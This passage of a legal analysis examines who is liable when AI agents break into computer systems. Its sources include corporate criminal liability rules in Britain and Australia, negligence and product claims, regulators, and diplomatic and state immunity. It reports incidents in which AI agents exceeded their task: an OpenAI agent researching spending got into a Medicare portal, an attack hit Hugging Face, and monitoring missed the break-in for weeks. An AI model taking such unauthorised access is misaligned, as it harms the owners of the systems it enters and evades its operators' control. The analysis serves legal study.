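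The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed the doctrine for a list of economic crimes, which did not include hacking. It made a company guilty if a senior manager committed one of these crimes while acting within the scope of their authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this rule to all offences on 29 June 2026. That was ten days after the Medicare break-in (by Canberra time) and nine days before OpenAI began the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Dechert's *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists computer misuse among the offences the rule now covers.

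A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how the organisation's activities are run, or in running them, according to Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Osborne Clarke, in *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), says that actual influence matters more than job title, so the head of a model-testing team could well qualify. Prosecutors do not have to show that the company authorised the crime or knew about it, and Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, writes that good compliance procedures are no defence.

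The section also applies to some foreign companies. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a company can be liable for some conduct that takes place wholly abroad. This could matter for hacking, because British courts can try a person who breaks into a computer in Britain from another country. If a senior manager in California ordered an AI agent to break into a British hospital's network, the manager's Californian company might be guilty too.

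None of this helps much with case B, because section 250 applies only if a senior manager commits the offence. It increases the number of people whose guilt can make a company guilty, but it doesn't change whether a manager who carelessly approves a badly isolated test is guilty.

Failure-to-prevent offences look more suitable because they concern a company's precautions. British law has them for bribery, for helping others to evade tax and, since September 2025, for fraud, though the fraud offence applies only to large organisations. The company is guilty if a person associated with it commits the crime, unless it had proper procedures to prevent this. There is no such offence for hacking, and one modelled on the existing offences would not cover case B, because they all require an associated person, such as an employee, a subsidiary or a legal agent, to have committed the underlying crime,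 and an AI agent cannot commit a crime.

### Australia's Part 2.5

Part 2.5 of Australia's *Criminal Code* has the most ambitious rules on corporate liability. Under section 12.1, a company can be guilty of any offence. If the offence is punishable only by imprisonment, the court imposes a fine. Section 12.2 treats the physical elements of an offence as the company's when an "employee, agent or officer" commits them within the scope of their employment or authority.

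Section 12.3 attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the commission of the offence". A prosecutor can prove this from the conduct of the board or of a "high managerial agent", meaning someone senior enough to represent the company's policy. If the prosecutor relies on a high managerial agent's conduct, the company has a defence if it took due care to prevent that conduct. The prosecutor can also prove authorisation or permission by showing that the company had a corporate culture that encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. "Culture" includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices across the company or in the part of it where the events happened.

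These provisions allow courts to convict a company that has impeccable official rules but whose staff all know that nobody follows them. They have also drawn criticism. The attorney-general asked the Australian Law Reform Commission to review the system, and the terms of reference, reproduced in the commission's final report (ALRC, 2020), mentioned its complexity and the difficulties of using it.

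### Can an AI agent be an "employee, agent or officer"?

An AI agent has no employment contract and has not been appointed an officer, so "agent" is the only word that might fit, and Part 2.5 does not define it. The security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. His examples concern inaccurate writing, contracts and medical advice, where a business can be liable without any criminal intent. They show why it would be unfair to let a business blame its software, but not that a criminal court can read "agent" this way.

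The wording of Part 2.5 suggests that "agent" means a person. One factor in judging a company's culture is whether the employee, agent or officer who committed the offence "believed on reasonable grounds" that senior managers would allow it. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's guide for practitioners also explains, in *12.2 Physical elements*, that most offences require a company to act "via the medium of a human agent". Writing about banks in *Caught in the Act*, the lawyer Gareth Kerr argues more broadly that rules like these do not easily accommodate acts done through computer programs and systems.

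For the Medicare break-in, a prosecutor can avoid the question of the AI agent's legal status. A researcher employed by OpenAI started the AI agent as part of the job, which surely counts as causing the access under the Code. Section 12.2 attributes the researcher's conduct to the company.

Another possibility is to attribute the access directly to the company. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a factory that lets a pollutant escape. The company has caused pollution, and nobody needs to identify the worker who left a valve open. An AI agent escaping a test environment is a reasonable comparison, but the hacking offence requires proof of intention, unlike many pollution offences.

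### Applying Part 2.5 to the Medicare break-in

The relevant offence, section 478.1, covers only data protected by an access control system. According to the email that Information Age reproduces, the model got the server to carry out instructions through the public reporting interface, "without a private account or password". OpenAI's lawyers might argue that no access control system protected the data. The better answer is probably that the interface was set up to release only published statistics, and that the model got past that restriction. A court would need technical evidence about the server to decide.

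The mental element is much harder to prove. A prosecutor must prove that OpenAI intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. There is no public evidence that the board or a senior manager wanted anyone to enter the portal. Under section 12.3(5), a prosecutor cannot prove intention or knowledge by showing that the board or a high managerial agent was reckless. Proof that an executive approved the run despite an obvious risk would therefore not be enough.

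That leaves corporate culture, where lawyers disagree about what Part 2.5 means. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence* sets out law professor Eric Colvin's view that fault can be found in a company's culture "even though it is not present in any individual". If Colvin is right, the prosecutor doesn't need to find a guilty researcher. It might be enough that the research team had no working practice of keeping its AI agents out of other people's systems.

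The department disagrees, arguing in its guide that a company can authorise or permit "the commission of the offence" only if there is an offence, so some human must have acted with the required fault. It gives the example of a construction company that neglects safety, and a crane driver who kills a worker as a result. The company might be guilty of manslaughter by negligence. But the department suggests that, on Colvin's reading, nothing obvious would stop a prosecutor from calling it murder, because the same poor culture would establish an intention to kill.

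The crane example is a strong objection, but the statute's wording gives Colvin some support. Section 12.3(5) limits only the two routes that depend on the board and senior managers, and the department has to infer a similar limit for the culture provisions. The words "failed to create and maintain" also describe an omission by the company, which need not involve any particular person. The guide does not bind courts, and they have had few chances to decide the point. Courts still seem more likely to adopt the department's reading in a hacking case, since judges are reluctant to treat carelessness as intention when a criminal statute is ambiguous.

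If a court adopted Colvin's reading, the prosecutor would point out that OpenAI ran the model without its usual public safeguards and that its monitoring missed the break-in for weeks. Dana McKay of RMIT University told Information Age that calling the model "misaligned" was "a bit disingenuous", because developers program such models to overcome obstacles. If internal messages showed researchers praising AI agents that got past blocked websites, the prosecutor could use McKay's point to make a serious argument about the company's culture.

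The defence would reply that the statute concerns compliance with the law against hacking, and that poor monitoring is not the same as tolerance of crime. OpenAI searched billions of runs for misconduct, reported what it found and apologised. It also promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. Most of this happened after the Hugging Face attack became public, so it is weaker evidence of the research team's culture in June.

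*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal decision on automated trading, suggests another way to choose whose state of mind counts. The court had to decide whether a party had known of a mistake when two computer programs made a contract. The majority looked at what the programmer knew, from writing the program until the contract was made. The case was civil and the programs followed fixed rules, so it is only a loose guide to AI agents. A court applying this approach to the Medicare break-in would look at the state of mind of the researcher, who as far as anyone knows wanted public spending figures.

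Section 12.4 would suit the facts much better, but it applies only to offences for which negligence is enough, and section 478.1 is not one of them. Under the text reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons*, a company can be negligent "when viewed as a whole", even if no individual was. A court may add together the conduct of any number of employees, and can take account of inadequate supervision or poor systems for getting information to the right people. The three engineers who each knew part of the danger would be a good example.

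A conviction would also be cheap. Where a statute provides only for imprisonment, Australian federal law lets a court impose up to five "penalty units" for each month of the maximum sentence, and five times as much on a company. A penalty unit was A$330 at the time of the break-in, so the maximum fine for one offence under section 478.1 would be

24 months × 5 × 5 × A$330 = A$198,000.

The prosecutor could bring several charges against OpenAI, but the evidence revealed at trial and a criminal record would threaten the company more than the fine.

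### The calls to prosecute OpenAI

Toby Walsh, who wants Australia to prosecute OpenAI, told Information Age that the company's officers should be held accountable and that the company could have prevented the break-ins by disconnecting its computers from the internet. McKay worried that letting the incident go unchallenged would set a bad social precedent. These are good reasons to want a legal response, but Walsh's argument about precautions is about negligence. Blaine Hattie, the lawyer in the same article, thought it would be "very difficult" to prove fault when an AI agent does something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend", and did not answer when the magazine asked whether it expected to have broken the law.

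Albanese promised in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences". By early December, the government had announced no referral to the federal police, and prosecutors had announced no charge. Services Australia had declined to say whether it would seek one while investigations continued.

The official review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found that OpenAI was constructive after its first report to Services Australia, but that the report's timing and method were inadequate. It called for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says that on 10 November the government accepted the review's 18 recommendations, which include considering a new failure-to-prevent offence. The government would have less need of such an offence if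 it were confident of a conviction under Part 2.5, although it might still want one that was easier to prove.

### Suing for negligence

Civil claims usually require less proof of fault than criminal charges. The standard of proof is also lower, since a claimant normally has to show only that their claim is more likely than not to be true. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes lawsuits as one of the main near-term routes to redress, because AI legislation is moving slowly, at least at the US federal level.

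In a negligence claim, the victim must prove that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused reasonably foreseeable harm of a kind that the law compensates. After the disclosures of summer 2026, an AI company would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in during a hacking test. The argument would be more plausible for a break-in in June by an AI agent researching medicine spending, because most of those disclosures came later.

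American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) to decide whether a defendant should have taken a precaution. A defendant is careless to skip a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. The imaginary company's runs end in a break-in one time in a thousand. If each break-in costs the victim $500,000, the expected loss is $500 a run. If proper isolation costs $100 a run and prevents nine break-ins in ten, it saves $450 in expected losses, and leaving it out is careless. Over ten thousand runs without isolation, the company would save $1 million and cost other people about $5 million.

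Real claimants rarely have such clear figures. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that under current American law, AI developers are liable only if they failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Isolating a hacking test from the internet is a well-established precaution. What a careful company should do with a research AI agent that needs the internet to do its job is less clear, because the industry has little settled practice. The victim would also need the company's internal records to show what went wrong, although the victim could demand them in a civil case.

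The hardest part of a negligence claim may be showing a kind of harm that courts compensate. Courts in many American states don't award negligence damages for purely financial loss unless the parties had a special relationship. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's supreme court rejected claims by businesses that had lost trade when a gas leak drove thousands of people out of a Los Angeles suburb. If an AI agent copied a company's files without damaging them, the company might face a similar objection when it claimed the cost of its investigators. If the agent corrupted the files, the company would have a better argument that it had suffered property damage. On the known facts, Services Australia could prove little harm beyond the cost of responding.

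A California law, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make AI companies automatically liable, because a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. It matters most at the start of a case, when a company might otherwise argue that the software's independent decision broke the causal link between the company's carelessness and the victim's loss.

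Courts may readily hold a company responsible for what its AI does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger damages for negligent misrepresentation. However, the passenger was the airline's customer. The victims in case B are strangers to the company, so they would have to do more to establish a duty of care.

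Herbosch (2025) observes in *Liability for AI Agents* that many scholars doubt whether ordinary liability law can cope with AI, because its behaviour is unpredictable and hard to explain. This doubt seems exaggerated for case B, where OpenAI's records identified both the model and the run. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues more generally that AI harms are likely to be fairly traceable to particular systems and the people behind them. Assigning liability is harder when the developer and the operator are different organisations and each blames the other. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees important gaps in liability, especially for developers.

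### Product liability and private hacking claims

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product without proof of carelessness. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. But the doctrine mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and it applies to things that a business supplies to others. It is a poor fit for the Medicare break-in because OpenAI's research team was using an internal model that the company had not sold to anyone. The claim would be more plausible if a customer bought an AI agent that wrecked a third party's machines.

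A victim can sue under the CFAA if it can prove a violation and meets one of several conditions, usually at least $5,000 of losses within a year. These losses can include the cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring data, which solves the problem of financial loss. Hugging Face, which had to reconstruct the attack from its logs, might well pass that threshold. But it would still have to prove that OpenAI intentionally accessed its computers, and the lower standard of proof in civil cases does not help if there was no such intention. The provision allowing these suits also excludes claims for "the negligent design or manufacture" of software, so a victim who describes case B as bad engineering would have to sue in ordinary negligence instead.

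### Regulators

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving intent. In *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had demanded documents from both companies on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, over possible consumer protection violations. The subpoenas do not establish that either company broke the law.

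To prove that a practice is unfair, the commission must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. That test would be easier to meet if an AI agent stole customers' records from an online shop than if it read the settings of an Australian government server. For a deception claim, the commission would compare what the company told the public about its safeguards with what its staff knew. Either way, the commission, not the victim, would bring the case, and the victim might get nothing from it except useful evidence.

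State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws, several of which impose a penalty for each violation. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may therefore produce the first substantial ruling on case B. The attorneys general earlier demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, which should make it harder for the company to argue later that evidence has been lost.

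| Route | Fault to prove | Harm to prove | Main obstacle in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care | Foreseeable harm of a kind the law compensates | Purely financial loss; duty to a stranger |
| Product liability | A defect, often without proof of carelessness | Usually injury or property damage | The company may not have supplied the model to anyone |
| Private CFAA claim | Intentional access without authorisation | Usually $5,000 of loss in a year | Nobody intended the access |
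| Federal Trade Commission | An unfair or deceptive practice; no intent | For unfairness, substantial injury to consumers | The victim may not be a consumer |
| State attorney general | Varies; often no intent | Varies | Penalties may go to the state |

For most victims in case B, negligence is the best of these claims, preferably brought in California, where AB 316 applies and several large AI companies have their headquarters. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, doubts that the present rules are enough to control AI companies. These rules may be adequate for a single victim with a provable repair bill, but they are much less so for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

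### Who can actually pay

Winning a lawsuit compensates the victim only if the victim can collect the judgment. OpenAI has money, and an Australian agency could sue it in California. The agency could also sue in Australia and ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment. Californian courts will often do this for ordinary damages, but not for fines. A small start-up could cause the same damage with a rented model and go bankrupt after the first claim. A larger company might run its riskiest tests through a subsidiary with few assets, and courts seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts without evidence of abuse.

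The victims in case A could in theory sue the contractor that ran the operation, but its assets are probably in the country that hired it, whose courts are unlikely to help. In case C the only possible defendants are further removed from the intrusion, such as the hosting companies or the developer of the open-weight model. A victim would have to show that the defendant was itself careless and that this carelessness caused the break-in.

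Insurance may cover damages that a smaller defendant can't pay. But Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that unpredictable AI failures are making it harder for insurers to judge foreseeability and causation, so they may exclude such claims or charge heavily for cover. Liability policies also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and California law forbids insurers to pay for a policyholder's wilful acts. A victim who proves that a start-up meant to break in might therefore collect less than one who proves only carelessness.

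## Diplomatic immunity: people, premises, archives and messages

A person who works at a foreign embassy may be immune from trial even when investigators know that person was behind an intrusion. The main rules are in the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a 1961 treaty with 193 parties. It protects diplomats and the buildings, files and messages of their mission, which is usually an embassy. An AI agent cannot be a diplomat, but it can run on an embassy's computer, which the host state's police are not allowed to search or seize.

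### Whom the Convention protects

Article 1 of the Convention defines a "diplomatic agent" as the head of a mission or a member of its diplomatic staff; the term has nothing to do with software. Under Article 4 the host state must approve an ambassador in advance, while Article 7 lets the sending state choose most other staff freely. Article 10 requires the sending state to tell the host's foreign ministry when staff arrive and leave. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Intercourse and Immunities with commentaries* (1958), the text from which governments negotiated the treaty, justifies this requirement on the ground that the host should know the names of the people who may claim immunity.

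Articles 29 and 31 protect a diplomatic agent from arrest, criminal prosecution and most civil claims. Other staff have different degrees of protection, which matters because the person looking after an embassy's AI agent may be a technician. The table covers only people who are not citizens or permanent residents of the host state. Its last row comes from a separate 1963 treaty on consulates.

| Staff member | Arrest | Criminal prosecution |
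|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic agent | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Embassy's administrative or technical staff | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Embassy's service staff, such as drivers | Allowed | Allowed, except for acts in the course of their duties |
| Career consular officer | Before trial, only for a grave crime and with a judicial decision | Allowed, except for acts in the exercise of consular functions |

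Software fits none of these categories, which cover only people whom a government has appointed or hired. A government might still give an AI system an official-sounding job, as Ukraine's foreign ministry did in 2024 when it introduced Victoria Shi, an AI-generated spokesperson on consular matters. If a government notified the host state that such a system was an attaché, the host state could refuse it without giving a reason. American courts recognise diplomatic status only if the State Department has accepted it, according to *Privileges and Immunities of Foreign Officials and Diplomatic and Consular Premises*, a draft chapter of an American restatement of foreign relations law. In any case, the people who start the AI agent are the ones who need immunity.

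A diplomatic passport does not by itself confer immunity. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers who had arrived from Moscow on diplomatic passports. The Russians were in The Hague, next to the headquarters of the international chemical weapons watchdog, with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in the boot of their hire car. The Dutch put them on a plane home and kept the equipment, which they could not lawfully have taken from inside the Russian embassy.

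### A server inside the embassy

Under Article 22, officials of the host state may not enter an embassy without the consent of the head of mission, and may not search or seize what is in it. The International Law Commission explained that this applies even to officials with a court order. Police investigating an AI agent therefore cannot seize the server it runs on if the server is in an embassy.

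The wording of Article 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not settle whether a host state's police may search an embassy's server over the internet. Austria's government said in 2024 that a host state may not do this without express consent, according to *Diplomatic and consular law* in the International cyber law: interactive toolkit. *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a summary in the Georgetown Journal of International Law, reports that most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding guide to international law on cyber operations, took the same view. A ban on remote searches without consent is an inference from the treaty, but a sound one, because Article 22 forbids searches as well as entry, and police who copy an embassy's files from their own desks have searched them.

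Article 22 also obliges the host state to protect the embassy from intruders. This duty is hard to carry out if a criminal has taken over an embassy's server and is using it to attack others. The host must take appropriate steps once it knows, but it cannot inspect the server to find out whether the embassy is itself responsible for the attacks. The obvious step is to tell the embassy, but if the embassy is responsible, this would warn it that the attacks have been noticed.

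Article 27 protects a mission's communications for official purposes. According to Denza's *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, the most controversial issue in 1961 was whether embassies could have their own radio transmitters. Some governments feared that a transmitter in a building they could not enter would broadcast propaganda. The final text requires the host's consent for a transmitter, but the negotiators dropped wording that might have implied a right to inspect it. The Convention has no consent rule for computers, so an embassy does not need to ask the host before installing an AI agent.

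The Tallinn experts concluded that a host may not cut or slow an embassy's internet connection. But commands that an AI agent sends into someone else's network are probably not "official correspondence", which Article 27 limits to correspondence relating to the mission and its functions. Article 3 allows missions to gather information only by lawful means. The host cannot separate the malicious traffic from the rest without reading the embassy's messages, but the victim can record and block whatever reaches its own machines.

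### Rented servers, logs and model weights

Article 24 makes a mission's archives and documents inviolable "wherever they may be". The host state may not seize or inspect them, or let anyone use them in court. The Convention does not define archives, and its drafters were thinking of paper, so applying Article 24 to cloud computing depends on later judgments and commentary.

The leading British judgment concerned a leaked cable from the American embassy in London. Opponents of a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands wanted to use it as evidence, and in 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that they could. Lord Sumption's test was whether the mission's staff controlled the document, directly or through the terms on which they had passed it to another part of their government. CMS's *Wikileaks cables are admissible in English court proceedings* explains that the cable had probably come from the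 State Department's archive in Washington, not the embassy's, and that newspapers had already published it.

On this test, the files of an AI agent on a rented server would be archives if the embassy's staff controlled the account, but not if the foreign ministry at home did. State immunity might still protect the ministry's property. *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025) cites a suggestion by the lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias that control means being able to access, change, delete or transfer the data. Control need not be exclusive, so data on a commercial cloud service can qualify. The paper is about international organisations, but their protections are often modelled on the Convention, so the argument applies fairly well to embassies.

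They are more doubtful that the machine itself is protected. A server that a mission rents for its sole use might count as premises, because the Convention covers rented parts of buildings, but a shared server would not. British law is stricter, because under a 1987 Act land counts as diplomatic premises only if the government has accepted or consented to it. An embassy therefore could not turn a rack in a commercial data centre into diplomatic premises merely by renting it. Estonia made a special treaty with Luxembourg to protect the computers there that hold its government data, which suggests that it did not want to rely on the general rules.

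Cloud servers are often in a third country, and experts disagree about whether that country must respect the inviolability of archives stored there. Most of the Tallinn group thought it must. Moulin, in *The rules disconnected from territorial integrity*, accepts that Articles 24 and 27 apply online but treats them as binding only between the sending and receiving states. If Moulin is right, police in Dublin could search an Irish server holding the files of an embassy in London, unless another rule prevented it.

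If the embassy uses a commercial AI model, there is a good argument that the provider's own record of what staff typed is not part of the embassy's archives, because customers usually cannot change or delete records that a provider keeps to investigate misuse. The embassy would reply that its contract required confidentiality. No court is known to have decided the question.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to classify as archives. *Inviolability of Diplomatic Archives*, an article from the 1940s, describes archives as all the official files a diplomat preserves, such as instructions from home and copies of notes sent. Weights are more like a machine than a record, but the 1963 treaty on consulates counts "ciphers and codes" as archives, and those are also tools. Lord Sumption also considered a document's contents irrelevant to whether it belongs to the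 archives. Weights that an embassy had adapted for its own use might therefore qualify. The case would be much weaker for an unmodified open-weight model, which has no confidentiality to protect.

Taken literally, the control test would protect even an AI agent that had copied itself onto a ministry's server, as long as the embassy could still direct it. A court would surely refuse to treat a tool used to break into the ministry's systems as part of the embassy's archive. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) notes that the Supreme Court left room for extraordinary circumstances such as state security.

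### Worked example: an AI agent breaks into a ministry

Suppose an AI agent on a server in a foreign embassy in London enters the Ministry of Defence's network and copies the plans of a warship. The ministry traces the connection to the embassy and blocks it. The ministry's own logs are not part of the embassy's archives, so a British court could use them as evidence. Immunity doesn't make the intrusion lawful. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations obliges everyone with immunity to respect the host's laws, and it forbids using the embassy in ways incompatible with a mission's functions.

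The rule on the use of the building would matter most if nobody had ordered the break-in. Global Challenges' *Diplomatic Relations, Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Threats* (2025) reports that many states are developing AI tools for their missions' routine work. If an attaché asked an AI agent for a summary of British naval policy, the agent might go too far, as OpenAI's did with Medicare. The attaché would have broken no hacking law, having intended no break-in, but Britain could still complain that the embassy had been used for the attack.

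The Foreign Office would first ask the ambassador to stop the AI agent, preserve its records and say who had started it. If the police had a suspect, the Foreign Office could ask the sending state to waive immunity under Article 32. Only that state can waive immunity, and it must do so expressly. Waiver would allow the individual to be prosecuted, but the police would still need separate consent to enter the server room. Georgia waived immunity in 1997 for a diplomat whose drunk driving had killed a teenager in Washington, but a government is much less likely to do so for an officer who was following its orders.

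Britain's next option is expulsion. Under Article 9 it can declare any diplomat *persona non grata* (unwelcome) without giving reasons, so it does not have to prove who typed the instruction. The sending state must then recall the diplomat or end their functions at the mission. Britain can reject technical staff in the same way. But expulsion does not affect the server, so the AI agent can keep working, and colleagues at the embassy or officials at home can give it new instructions.

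Expulsion can still punish the sending state. In December 2016 the United States expelled 35 Russian officials, partly over the hacking of Democratic Party emails, although the twelve officers it later charged with that hacking belonged to military intelligence units in Moscow. Losing staff hurts a government whose embassy also recruits human sources, but a government that relies mainly on software would lose less. Article 11, which allows a host to limit a mission's size, has the same weakness because it covers only staff, and an embassy can run a thousand AI agents without hiring anyone.

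The toolkit notes that a host state may be able to use countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts in response to another state's breach. But under the rule in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, countermeasures must still respect diplomatic inviolability, even if Britain wanted to break into the embassy's server only to shut the AI agent down. Britain also has a practical reason for restraint. Rosalyn Higgins observes that nearly every host state has embassies abroad and wants the same protection for them. If Britain hacked a guilty embassy's server, it would have trouble objecting when others did the same to British embassies on weaker evidence.

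The last resort is to break off relations, as Britain did in 1984 after someone inside the Libyan mission in London shot and killed a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher. Everyone in the mission left under immunity, and police searched the building only afterwards. Article 45 requires the host to respect and protect the premises and archives even after relations end, so the files on an abandoned server would remain protected, though an embassy with a few days' notice would probably have wiped them.

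### The diplomat who launches an AI agent and leaves

Full immunity lasts until the diplomat leaves the country or has had a reasonable time to do so, which the United States generally takes to be 30 days. After that, Article 39(2) leaves residual immunity only for acts "in the exercise of his functions as a member of the mission". Suppose the attaché launched the AI agent in March and went home in April, the agent broke in in June, and the attaché returned as a tourist in September. The attaché's own act was the launch, so the later date of the break-in should not matter unless the attaché was still sending instructions from home, which would not be acts of a member of the mission.

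If the attaché had been stealing designs to sell, a prosecution could probably go ahead. In 2016 an American court denied residual immunity to a former diplomat accused of hiding embezzled money. An operation ordered by the attaché's government is harder to classify. A prosecutor would argue that spying cannot be a mission function, because Article 3 mentions only lawful means of gathering information. But in *Swarna v. Al-Awadi* (2010) an American appeals court counted acts "directly imputable to the state" as mission functions, and that seems to describe an ordered intrusion.

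The defence has the better argument. If every illegal act fell outside a diplomat's functions, residual immunity would give almost no protection against criminal charges. Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar view in 1997 in the case of a former Syrian ambassador to East Germany, whom prosecutors accused of letting terrorists remove explosives from the embassy before a bombing in West Berlin. The court treated the ambassador's conduct as official but allowed the prosecution, because the immunity had bound East Germany, the host state, and not the Federal Republic.

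That second part of the ruling matters for remote attacks. A diplomat posted to Vienna who uses an AI agent to break into a ministry in London has diplomatic immunity in Austria but generally not in Britain. British prosecutors could charge the diplomat, who might still claim functional immunity as a state official. A diplomat posted to London would be better protected from British prosecution for the same attack, at least until both went home.

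### Consulates

Consular officers, who deal with matters such as visas and passports, have less protection than diplomats. Hacking a ministry is not a consular function, so an officer who launched an AI agent to do it could face trial. Arrest before trial requires a "grave crime", which the United States interprets as a felony. That includes espionage but not a basic CFAA offence with a one-year maximum sentence.

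The sending state may be able to secure broader immunity for the officer later. In December 2013, American authorities arrested Devyani Khobragade, India's deputy consul general in New York, over a domestic worker's visa and pay. India transferred her to its United Nations mission, which gave her full diplomatic immunity, and a court dismissed the indictment. Prosecutors obtained a new one after she had left the country.

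A consulate's files have much the same protection as an embassy's. LASD's *Consular Premises, Archives, Documents, Etc*, guidance for sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles, describes consular archives as inviolable at all times and in any place. The building has less protection, which covers only the part used exclusively for consular work. Officials may also assume consent to enter if there is a fire or similar disaster, though an uncontrolled AI agent on a server is unlikely to qualify.

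A host state can also close a consulate without ending diplomatic relations. In July 2020 the United States gave China 72 hours to close its consulate in Houston, which American officials called a centre of espionage. China responded by closing the American consulate in Chengdu. Closing a consulate removes its servers as well as its staff, so it does more than expelling staff to stop an AI agent running there, although 72 hours is ample time to copy the software elsewhere.

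## State immunity and the need to tie the act to a state

Most government hackers work in their own country, where they don't have diplomatic immunity or need it. If Case A reaches a foreign court, the defence is more likely to rely on state immunity, which protects the foreign state, or functional immunity, which protects its officials. For either immunity, the court must decide whether the intrusion was the state's act. Tracing can identify who ran the AI agent, but separate legal rules determine whether that person's conduct counts as a state's.

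### When an intrusion counts as a state's act

The International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts, set out these rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts accept most of them as customary international law, the binding rules that come from what states consistently do. Under the Articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owes to another state. Four of the Articles cover most of the ways a government might use an AI agent.

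| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as ministries, armed forces and intelligence services | An intelligence service runs the AI agent itself |
| 5 | Bodies that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A company with a legal mandate for cyber operations runs it |
| 8 | A person or group acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A ministry hires hackers, who use an AI agent for the job |
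| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government takes over a private hacker's operation and continues it |

A state must do more than approve of an act to adopt it under Article 11. On the evidence before the International Court of Justice, the students who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 were not acting for the state when they did so. The court held that the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it and decided that it would continue. If a minister merely praised an AI agent's intrusion, the state would not have adopted it.

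The Articles contain no general requirement of intention or negligence. The lack of a guilty mind protects most people in Case B, but it protects a state only if the obligation it broke has a mental element. Article 7 also makes a state responsible for officials who exceed their authority. In the *Caire* claim (1929), Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French boarding-house keeper, took him to their barracks and later killed him. Mexico was responsible because they had used their position as officers, even though nobody had authorised the crime. On the same reasoning, the unsanctioned actions of the UK AI Security Institute's AI agents were very probably Britain's acts, although nobody at the institute is known to have wanted them. They were unlawful only if they also breached an obligation to another state.

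### Can Article 8 cover software?

Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons", which does not obviously include an AI agent. Samuli Haataja, in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), sees little difficulty in extending the rules to software. The Commission's commentary on Article 8 also uses the word "entities" and does not require an entity to have separate legal status. Haataja imagines a government that makes its software a legal person to disown the software's acts. This would fail because attribution depends on the software's factual link with the state, not its status in national law.

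Courts will seldom need to treat an AI agent as a person. Haataja mainly argues that the agent is a tool of whoever deploys it. If a ministry's staff run the agent, Article 4 already covers them. If hired hackers run it, they are the "persons" in Article 8, and the only question is how closely the ministry directed them.

In treating autonomous software as a tool, Haataja assumes that it can only follow its programming, so whatever it does remains within the goal that people gave it. That assumption is now harder to defend. No programmer wrote the steps by which OpenAI's AI agent got into the Medicare portal, and its goal was to answer a harmless question about spending. This makes little difference when a state organ runs the software, since the organ chose to run it, but it matters more when a state works through a contractor, because the state is then responsible only for what it instructed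 or controlled.

The standard of control is high. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but refused to attribute the rebels' abuses to it because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. Calling the group in Case A "state-sponsored" therefore does not establish that its intrusions were China's acts. Attribution is straightforward if the group's members were intelligence officers, but if they were contractors, somebody must show that a Chinese official instructed or controlled the campaign. British criminal law is easier to satisfy. Under the National Security Act, funding alone can make conduct "for or on behalf of a foreign power", so a contractor could be guilty of spying for a state that is not responsible for the spying under international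 law.

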